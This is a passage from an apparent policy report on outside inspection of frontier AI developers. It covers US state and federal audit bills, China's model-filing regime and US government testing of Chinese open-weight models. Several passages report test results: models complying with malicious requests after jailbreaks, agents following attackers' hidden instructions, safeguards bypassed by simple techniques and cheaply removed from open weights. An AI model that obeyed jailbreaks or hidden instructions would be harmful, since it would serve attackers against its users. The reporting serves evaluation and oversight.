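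The evidence for bias in METR's findings is weaker. METR publicly rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report, and its tests of internal monitoring found new weaknesses at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. It probably would not have published these criticisms if it wanted only to please the companies. A subtler bias is still possible, because a company can accept criticism of its methods more easily than a conclusion that it should stop training a model. METR hasn't publicly reached that conclusion about any company, so its independence on that question is untested.

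Anthropic gave METR employee-like access about six weeks after launching Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests. This is compatible with a fear of setting a precedent for government inspection but provides little evidence of one. A company can end a private arrangement more easily than it can get rid of a government inspector, so Anthropic may have seen admitting METR as a less risky precedent. But the White House had reportedly asked American developers to keep new models from British testers, which could also explain the choice, since METR is American. Anthropic's cooperation with AISI before September is also evidence against a general aversion to government inspectors.

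## Bills that would require audits, from California's SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act

METR can examine Anthropic only as long as Anthropic lets it. Since 2024, legislators in three states and in Congress have proposed bills that would instead require large developers to hire an outside auditor. California's governor vetoed the first of these bills, and two later ones became law only after the audit requirement was removed. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026, and a stronger one is before Congress.

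### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. It mainly covered developers that had spent more than $100m training a very large model. The auditor would have checked whether the developer was complying with the bill, which banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would have been hard to check this without judging how dangerous the model was.

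The bill gave trade secrets some protection. The state's attorney general could demand the full audit report, but competitors couldn't get it through a public-records request because it was exempt.

The audit requirement was a late addition to SB 1047. The *SB 1047* analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed starting audits in 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the part of his veto message quoted in the same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom accepted the need for safety protocols but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

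Newsom then convened a working group, which recommended third-party assessments. In July 2025, the committee responded by adding an annual audit to SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. The audit would have been much easier on developers, since it only checked whether a company followed its own safety protocol. It would have started in 2030, to give the few AI auditors time to grow into an industry, and would have exempted companies with annual revenue under $100m. Companies could remove trade secrets from the documents they published, but they could not use a contract to stop an outside assessor from reporting certain concerns to the attorney general or federal officials.

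SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), but without the audit requirement. It isn't clear who got the clause removed. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations opposed it unless amended. They had taken these positions before the committee proposed an audit, so they must have first objected to something else in the bill.

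The industry's influence is better documented in New York. The legislature passed an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was dropped during months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Springfield Business Journal reports instead that New York required a single audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply. The NYU account is probably right about the final law, because two law firms that compared the state laws in July 2026 both treated Illinois as the only state that required an audit.

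### Illinois enacts an audit

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The rest of the law closely follows California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (an official text from before final passage), requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m to hire an auditor each year from 2028. The auditor must have access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither firm may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

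The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the company publishes. In return, the company can make the auditor work on its premises and forbid it to copy documents or take notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Illinois officials can also ask for the report, but they too get it with redactions, so a developer has to trust the auditor with its secrets but can keep them from the state. This is a major change from SB 1047, which would have let California's attorney general read everything.

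OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, and Anthropic helped shape it. The Daily Herald reports that amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic and others by clarifying the auditor's qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Other technology companies lobbied hard against the bill, according to the NYU center. TechNet, an industry association, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This objection would have been stronger against SB 1047, because an auditor in Illinois mostly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, although assessing the company's internal controls also takes some judgement.

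SB 315 also lets a developer comply by following a federal law or standard, but only if that law or standard requires an equivalent audit. A signed testing agreement, which OpenAI asked California to accept in 2025, would not be enough.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill provides for two kinds of audit, for developers of different sizes.

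Under the federal bill, a "large" developer would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois. Several passages are nearly identical, including those on note-taking and work on company premises. The protections that Illinois legislators added partly at Anthropic's request may become national rules, an example of how a company can benefit from negotiating the first version. The federal bill would also give auditors access to staff and computer systems.

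It protects secrets less in one respect, because two of its clauses together seem to give the Commerce Department the whole audit report. One requires the company to send the government a redacted copy, but the other requires it to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions under the same section.

A "very large" developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private firm licensed by a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough, even if the company follows its own framework. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requires far more judgement than the Illinois audit, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

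The verifier would send a report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months, so the company couldn't soften the findings first. The company could impose only "narrowly tailored" confidentiality rules on the verifier, and the report would have to describe any important limit on access. The company could redact the public version, but officials could read the full report and challenge excessive redactions. The report would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act.

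| Audit | Developers covered | What the auditor checks | Who in government can see the full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Training cost above $100m | Compliance with the bill's safety duties | Attorney general |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual revenue above $500m | Mainly compliance with the company's own framework | Nobody, under the engrossed text |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Over three years, revenue above $50m and at least $1bn spent on AI | Compliance with the company's own framework | Commerce Department |
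| FRONTIER Act, very large | Over three years, revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn spent on AI | Whether the precautions are adequate | Commerce and Justice departments |

All four apply only to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, apart from some fine-tuned versions under SB 1047.

The company chooses the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. But the government must revoke the verifier's licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a good enough remedy. That should encourage verifiers to report anything doubtful. However, the bill protects even careless verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

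A developer could lose its market after a bad finding. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. The developer could get a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. For less urgent problems, the developer would have to explain in writing how it would respond, and regulations would specify when it had to fix them.

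Two other provisions offer developers something in return. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Trahan's summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. The bill would also make the emergency order the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might have helped Anthropic keep Fable 5 on the market in June 2026. But the June letter cited military-intelligence uses, so officials could argue that a similar letter would still be lawful because it had a different basis.

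The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and there has been no public sign of a committee vote since. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

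### Why OpenAI supports an audit now

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, supported SB 315 in 2026, and backed parts of the FRONTIER Act on 15 September 2026. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the company's first support for a federal mandate for third-party assessment. Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, announced the support at a meeting with lawmakers. Because OpenAI backed only parts of the bill, it could still oppose the rest, including the amount of access or the power to suspend a model.

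OpenAI's change of position on bills that contain audits may not reflect a new view of audits. SB 1047 also included a shutdown requirement and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and OpenAI argued at the time that Congress should regulate frontier safety. It could have opposed the bill for those reasons without having a strong view of the audit.

OpenAI says it wants one national standard, with compatible state laws as a route to it. The FRONTIER Act would provide the relief from state law that OpenAI requested in March 2025, but that relief would now come with compulsory inspection. Wanting relief from state law can't fully explain OpenAI's position, because OpenAI also supported SB 315, a state law that doesn't displace any other state's rules.

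Critics think OpenAI cares more about other provisions. AnIntent, a blog and a fairly weak source, reports that the company had earlier backed a separate Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm. It concludes that audits are only a cost for OpenAI, while liability threatens its existence. That is plausible, but the FRONTIER Act wouldn't do much to reduce developers' liability. Its immunity covers verifiers, not developers, and states could still enforce their general laws. A developer might use a good report in court as evidence that it had been careful, but a bad report would help the other side.

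The limited launch of GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face break-in in summer 2026 probably mattered too. After them, OpenAI could no longer expect to avoid scrutiny, and it may have preferred a law with deadlines and hearings to more requests from the White House. This would also explain why it supported both state and federal audits in the same year.

### Where the other developers stand

Anthropic has been the most consistent supporter of compulsory inspection. In an August 2024 letter quoted by TechYes, Amodei told Newsom that amendments had "substantially improved" SB 1047 and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company also endorsed SB 53, but the final law did not require audits, so the endorsement isn't evidence of its views on them. Its support for SB 315 is much better evidence, and legislators largely met its requests about auditors and secrets. On 27 July 2026, four days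 after the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Amodei called for "mandatory safety testing", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. That supports the general idea but does not commit Anthropic to the bill.

Google and Meta sent Wiener objections to SB 1047. Google has since moved closer to accepting compulsory inspection. In March 2025 it supported federal tests only if they were voluntary, but in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body whose voluntary reviews might eventually become binding.

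Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued two weeks later that wide access to AI would protect people from a future controlled by a few companies and governments. That view is compatible with accepting an audit, but the FRONTIER Act would create a difficulty for Meta if the company publishes a model's weights, because the Act lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

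Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047. In September 2026 he called for American and Chinese developers to test each other's models before release (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). The proposal is odd for a company concerned about secrecy, because its competitors would be the inspectors.

xAI has been much less willing to disclose its training data. The digest of the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* describes an existing state law that requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about the data they used for training. In December 2025, xAI sued to block that law, AB 2013. It argued that information about its datasets was a trade secret, that forcing it to publish the information took its property without compensation, and that the law violated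 its freedom of speech. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win.

xAI's suit is consistent with its decision in Europe to sign only the safety chapter of the EU's code. In both places, xAI resisted public disclosure of its data more than outside examination of its models. The audit bills avoid much of this conflict by letting companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. A developer would find it harder to argue that a confidential audit destroys a secret, although it could still object to giving the government a copy.

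### An industry standards body

Hassabis proposed the standards body on 14 July, nine days before the FRONTIER Act was introduced. The industry would fund it, the federal government would oversee it, and it would test models before their release. The proposal follows the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that supervises American brokers. FINRA's members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. A firm generally has to belong to FINRA to do business with the public, so a firm that is expelled loses access to the market.

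Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed creating such a body. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks began before Amodei called for coordinated testing and audits on 12 September. Rubio-Licht cites a CNN report that Hassabis's essay prompted the talks.

For a developer worried about precedent, this has clear advantages over the FRONTIER Act. The companies would help write the tests and could revise them without waiting for Congress. Inspectors who specialised in AI might also need less explanation and cause shorter delays. But unless a law required membership, a company that disliked a finding could leave. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as compulsory fixes.

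How well a standards body kept secrets would depend on who ran it. It might leak less than a government agency if its staff were independent and its members never saw the results. But if executives from the member companies sat on its technical committees, they could learn a good deal about one another's plans.

The companies would also take an antitrust risk. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts often accept common safety standards because they can benefit customers, but companies can also use a standard to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a private fire-safety association's meeting to vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and the Supreme Court refused to give one of the steel companies antitrust immunity.

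A similar case could arise in AI if three developers of closed models agreed to define a safe model as one its maker can withdraw after release. No open-weight model could meet this standard, because its developer can't recall the copies. The three companies might sincerely believe the rule is necessary, but an open-weight developer could reasonably complain that its competitors had shut it out of the market, particularly if customers or insurers started to insist on the standard.

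An agreement among companies on how to test for dangerous abilities would carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to delay releases, especially if any company could join and an independent body judged the results. Delays would make customers wait longer for new products and put companies under less pressure to compete. Sharing launch dates to schedule tests could raise similar problems. Real federal supervision would reduce the risk, and a statute could settle the matter by giving the body explicit antitrust protection.

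Lobbying for a law carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing on private rules, because American antitrust law generally allows companies to ask legislators for a rule even if they want it because it will hurt a competitor. So if OpenAI or Anthropic did want to use audits against smaller rivals, lobbying for a bill such as the FRONTIER Act would be the sensible way to do it.

### Do the bills burden smaller rivals?

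White House adviser David Sacks has repeatedly described the push for oversight as "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it (Olson, 2026, in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, another investor, thought Amodei was sincere but said the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term".

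A slowdown could protect the leading developers by stopping others from catching up, but an audit requirement helps them only if it costs their rivals more than it costs them. That depends largely on who must be audited.

The thresholds exclude most small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said it covered only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte). Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. A start-up that customises another company's model with a modest amount of computing power would have no obligations under the bill.

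The spending test covers some companies that Illinois would not. A young developer that had earned $60m and spent $1.2bn on AI over three years would need a federal audit, even with annual revenue far below Illinois's $500m threshold. Conversely, a frontier developer with $600m in annual revenue that had spent only $700m on AI in three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the federal bill.

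Reliable estimates of what an audit would cost are hard to find, but the thresholds limit how heavy the burden could be. A developer that only just counts as large spends about $333m a year on AI, so an annual audit costing $5m would add 1.5%. One that only just counts as very large spends about $3.3bn a year and also needs a licensed verifier. If the verifier cost another $25m, the two together would add 0.9%. For a company spending ten times as much, they would add 0.09%, unless its size made the work more expensive. The burden is proportionally heavier for the smallest of these companies, but an audit would have to cost over $33m a year to take up a tenth of that company's AI spending.

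OpenAI's choices are hard to explain as an attempt to burden small rivals. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold and would have covered a company with a single $100m model, for which a $5m audit would have equaled 5% of the training cost. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to hurt such companies, it should have preferred SB 1047 to the FRONTIER Act. It opposed SB 1047, though the bill's other duties would also have applied to OpenAI and may have outweighed any advantage.

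Most of the visible lobbying against audits did not come from small developers. TechNet represents technology executives across the industry, and the California opponents included broad business groups. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which covered a draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, quoted industry criticism of an "aggressive auditing regime". Large companies had many reasons of their own to object to such a regime.

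The audits could also disadvantage smaller developers indirectly, through a shortage of auditors. Few organisations can assess a frontier model, and the licensed ones would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. Olson reports that sceptics already consider METR too close to Anthropic. If the biggest companies hired most of the available experts as verifiers, a large developer outside that group might pay more for its annual audit or struggle to find an auditor. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, expects the bill to create a competitive market that would ease the shortage. The bill delays the verifier requirement until a year after the first licensed firm has room for a client, but it includes no similar delay for developers that need only the annual audit.

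OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, which gives them a competitive reason to support the audits in the FRONTIER Act. The law would impose a similar burden on rivals that had promised less, and none of them could gain an advantage by refusing. It would affect large rivals more than start-ups. Companies have to count the revenue and spending of their affiliates, so Meta and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, would probably both be very large developers.

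The bill would be harder to enforce against foreign competitors. Its definitions could cover a Chinese developer that does business in the United States, but an American auditor would have little chance of getting into the developer's offices. If customers could still download its models, a Chinese company might benefit from a rule that raised its American competitors' costs. Olson notes that attempts to control AI could lead to restrictions on Chinese models, which many American businesses use because they are cheap. Those restrictions would help the leading American developers far more than an audit would, and a company that lobbied for them would face a much stronger charge of regulatory capture.

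## China's compulsory filing, and testing of open models without the developer's consent

China has had a form of compulsory inspection since 2023. Officials mainly check whether a model's answers are acceptable and pay much less attention to what the model can do. The US government has no such power over Chinese developers, but it has been able to test several of their models thoroughly because anyone can download the weights.

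### What a developer must do before launching in China

In July 2023 several Chinese ministries issued interim measures for services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. The measures exempt research, as well as business and industrial uses that don't serve the public directly. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final text gives a provider the responsibilities of a "producer of online information content", so it is accountable for forbidden output much as a publisher would be.

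A provider must assess its service's security and file with regulators if the service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as almost any popular chatbot could. According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the provider makes two filings, submitting the algorithm to the national internet regulator and the service to the regulator's provincial office.

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets out the safety requirements, and CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it. The website Tech Jack Solutions, which is not an official source, lists these tests and pass marks:

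- Staff check 4,000 items of training data by hand, and software checks a 10% sample, of which more than 98% must comply.
- At least 90% of the service's answers to 1,000 test questions must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it ought to refuse.
- The provider keeps a bank of test questions covering 31 categories of risk, and a keyword list covering 17 categories, which it updates every week.

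A developer can be confident of passing even if its service is only slightly above the pass mark. On a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions, a service that answers acceptably exactly 90% of the time would pass about half the time, while one that does so 92% of the time would pass about 99% of the time. The developer also knows the categories in advance, so it can train the model on similar questions.

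The Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 apps and features had completed a simpler registration with local offices, open to products that call a model already on file. A product must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

### What the filing leaves alone

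None of those pass marks measures dangerous abilities. A model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos could pass if its training data complied and it gave acceptable answers. The research exemption also lets a company train a very capable model and use it internally without filing anything.

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. If those standards cover training and internal use, developers will have to show officials much more than they do now.

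### When inspection is the price of entry

A Chinese developer that refuses to file gives up the consumer market at home, so it has little reason to refuse. It also has little need to worry about setting a precedent, because the duty exists whether or not any one company cooperates. Since filing is compulsory, it is almost no evidence of a company's motives or its confidence in its model.

Companies still have a reason to compete over how quickly they get approval, because a model that waits three months for it may be out of date when it launches. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry.

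The published counts don't suggest a growing bottleneck. Cui (2025) gives totals of 64 filed services in December 2023 and 302 a year later. The total had reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It grew by about 37 services a month in 2025, about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, and 66 a month in September and October 2026. But the regulator's notice counts only successful filings, so it doesn't show how long companies waited or how many gave up.

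There is even less evidence on whether filing exposes companies' secrets. The measures, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English, require providers, if officials ask, to explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work. Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential. The content tests need only questions and answers, whereas China and Russia earlier demanded to see foreign companies' source code. There seems to be no public record of information from a filing leaking to a competitor, though a Chinese company would have good reason not to complain publicly about its regulator.

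Leaks to the state may matter less to these companies than to an American one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that state investment funds and state-owned shareholders support leading Chinese developers. If so, the state already has other ways to learn their secrets.

The filing's effect on foreign developers is hard to determine. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, but their own restrictions on Chinese users would keep them out even if China required no filing. A foreign company that only wants an AI feature in its product can avoid showing the regulator a model of its own by building on a Chinese model that already has a filing number.

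### How CAISI tests a model without asking

DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, three of China's leading developers, publish the weights of their main models. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the American agency downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers, without using Z.ai's service. It checked that its copy worked properly by reproducing some of Z.ai's published test scores.

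Z.ai therefore had no logs of the questions and couldn't train its next model on them. The European Commission can order developers to switch off such logs, but CAISI got the same advantage without any legal power.

To compare models that took different tests, CAISI treats them like students in an exam. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

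p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability matches difficulty. CAISI estimates θ from the results on many tasks and then looks up when American models reached the same level. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. On a task where DeepSeek's model had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

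CAISI had published six evaluations of Chinese models by the end of September 2026, one of them jointly with Britain's AISI. Several used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

| Models | Published | Ability | Safeguards, content or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests after a common jailbreak; US models with 8% |
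| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | 40% on a hacking benchmark; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | Heavily censored in Chinese, much less so in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months behind US models | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 21% on ExploitBench; Mythos Preview scored 57% | Never refused to develop an attack in 10 tasks |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 32% on ExploitBench | Safeguards didn't prevent attempted attacks |
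| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Most capable open-weight model at hacking | |

Inspectors could test Kimi K3 less thoroughly because they didn't have its weights. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and promised the weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests and based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

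They did manage to run "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished once in 10 attempts. The American lead on ExploitBench was also large. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

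The gap has since narrowed fast. In July, UK AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. In December, it found that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). The testers didn't have to jailbreak the model, and each successful attack cost about $42.

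### How far to trust the results

CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to outcompete foreign ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was promoting American AI as well as warning about security when he said the results of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." CAISI put the remark near the top of its announcement.

The capability tests still look fairly sound. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose had put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, while a set that CAISI had committed to in advance put it eight months behind. Some of CAISI's benchmarks weren't public, so DeepSeek would have found it hard to train on them. CAISI acted like the sceptical regulator in Milgrom's argument, but it didn't have to assume the worst about what DeepSeek left out, because it could run the missing tests itself.

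CAISI has also published results favorable to Chinese developers. In 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in May 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on most benchmarks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were earlier found to be 12 times as likely as American ones to follow an attacker's hidden instructions, but none of the publicly known attacks of this kind worked on GLM-5.2.

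The comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran with the classifiers their developers provide to the public, while GLM-5.2 ran without any that Z.ai might add to its own service. CAISI acknowledged that testing Z.ai's service could have given different results. Its method is right for a company or attacker that hosts the model itself, but it may be unfair to Z.ai's service.

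The findings on censorship are the easiest to exaggerate. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, roughly as many as the older R1-0528, and with only 7% in English. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) describes a private test with hundreds of politically sensitive questions, which also had mixed results. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes when asked whether China violates human rights, and described the evidence. Yet Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official who favours restrictions on Chinese models, claims that their alignment with the party is deepening with every new model, in Mandarin, English and other languages.

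China's filing requirement may explain some of the censorship that CAISI measured. A developer has to train its model to avoid certain answers to get it approved in China, and CAISI then marks the model down for avoiding them. Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship may differ so much between languages because Moonshot concentrated on passing the Chinese test, though differences between Chinese and English training text could also be the cause.

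The Chinese government's assurances deserve at least as much doubt. An app's filing number shows customers that officials have accepted the service, but they designed the process largely around content they want to control, so the number isn't evidence that the app is secure.

### Reactions and sales

DeepSeek and Moonshot don't appear to have answered CAISI's findings publicly. They had little to gain, since a dispute would draw attention to the results and neither company could withdraw access.

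Z.ai did change how it released its next model, although it may have had its own reasons. In August 2026 it announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) also reported that Z.ai admitted it can't control how people use the model once the weights are released.

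The two weeks don't seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The paper was published for Anthropic, a competitor that restricts its own best hacking models and so benefits from the comparison. But the finding is plausible, since CAISI had seen similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. Publishing weights lets rivals inspect a model as easily as governments can, which a company that wants to keep its capabilities secret tries to prevent.

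There is no sign that bad results have hurt Chinese developers' business. In September 2025, CAISI reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. Chinese models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a story from the state news agency Xinhua. Chinese state media have a reason to promote that figure. However, the House Homeland Security Committee, which has its own reason to sound alarmed, also found that American businesses were increasingly adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, customisable and good enough.

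Investors weren't deterred either. Z.ai's market value rose from $7bn when it listed in January 2026 to $65bn in mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105m. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 came too late to affect most of that rise, but by then the agency had criticised models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. Still, adoption might have grown even faster without the reports. Kimi K2 Thinking did spread slowly, with a tenth of R1's downloads after a month, but CAISI published its evaluation of the model only after that month had ended.

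The greater commercial risk is that officials will use the tests to justify restrictions. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using the results to help decide which Chinese models American companies may host. Moonshot could lose significant business from these companies without ever having agreed to the tests, because its licence for Kimi K3 requires anyone running a model-hosting business with annual revenue above $20m to negotiate a separate agreement.

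### What open weights give away, and what they hide

A developer that publishes its weights gives outsiders more access to the finished model than OpenAI or Anthropic has usually given a government. Outsiders get full white-box access and can run as many tests as they can afford. They can also remove the model's safeguards, and the House committees estimate that the computing for this costs a few thousand dollars. Private companies have run tests too. According to *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously insecure code when a prompt touched on subjects politically sensitive in China.

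The developer still keeps its training data and most of its methods private, except for what it chooses to describe. Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3's weights, as TechInformed notes, but a company can omit whatever it wants from such a report. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying abilities from Anthropic's Fable 5 and using restricted American chips, some of them in Thailand. An inspector might find hints of the copying in the weights but couldn't tell from them where the chips were. To settle either question, the inspector would probably need access to Moonshot's records and staff.

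Officials also can't learn from open weights about models that a company hasn't released, or how it uses them internally. They see the finished model only when everyone else does, and the American pre-release review excludes open-weight models, so they get no time to strengthen their defences first. Even after release, they can be slow to publish results. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the former State Department official recalls that the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI published an evaluation only at the end of September.

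When a company like Moonshot publishes a model's weights, it therefore also accepts that anyone can inspect the finished model for as long as copies exist. It can't later negotiate over timing, safeguards or what the inspectors publish. It also misses the private warnings about flaws that OpenAI and Anthropic got from government testers in 2025. But its staff don't have to work on the inspection, and it doesn't have to show anyone its next model. A company that cares more about winning users than about hiding what its current model can do may find this trade-off worthwhile.

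The Chinese government could take this choice away. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the government might soon change its policy on open weights. The House committees cite reports that it has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. CAISI could still test the models it has already downloaded, but to test new ones it would need an account with the developer. The developer could then watch the tests and close the account.

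## How software, chemical and drug companies answered earlier demands for inspection

Governments asked companies to reveal technical secrets long before frontier AI existed. Software companies showed governments their source code from 2003 onwards, chemical companies accepted inspection under a treaty that took effect in 1997, and drug companies opposed a similar plan that collapsed in 2001. In all three cases, outsiders can see who agreed, who refused and, to some extent, what happened afterwards.

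### Microsoft and IBM show their source code

Source code is the text that programmers write, and reading it makes a program's weaknesses much easier to find. In January 2003, Microsoft (2003) announced that governments could read the source code for Windows free of charge. NATO and Atlas, a Russian organisation acting for a state agency, had already signed up, and Microsoft was talking to more than 20 countries. Officials had to come to the company's campus to read the most sensitive code, according to Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003).

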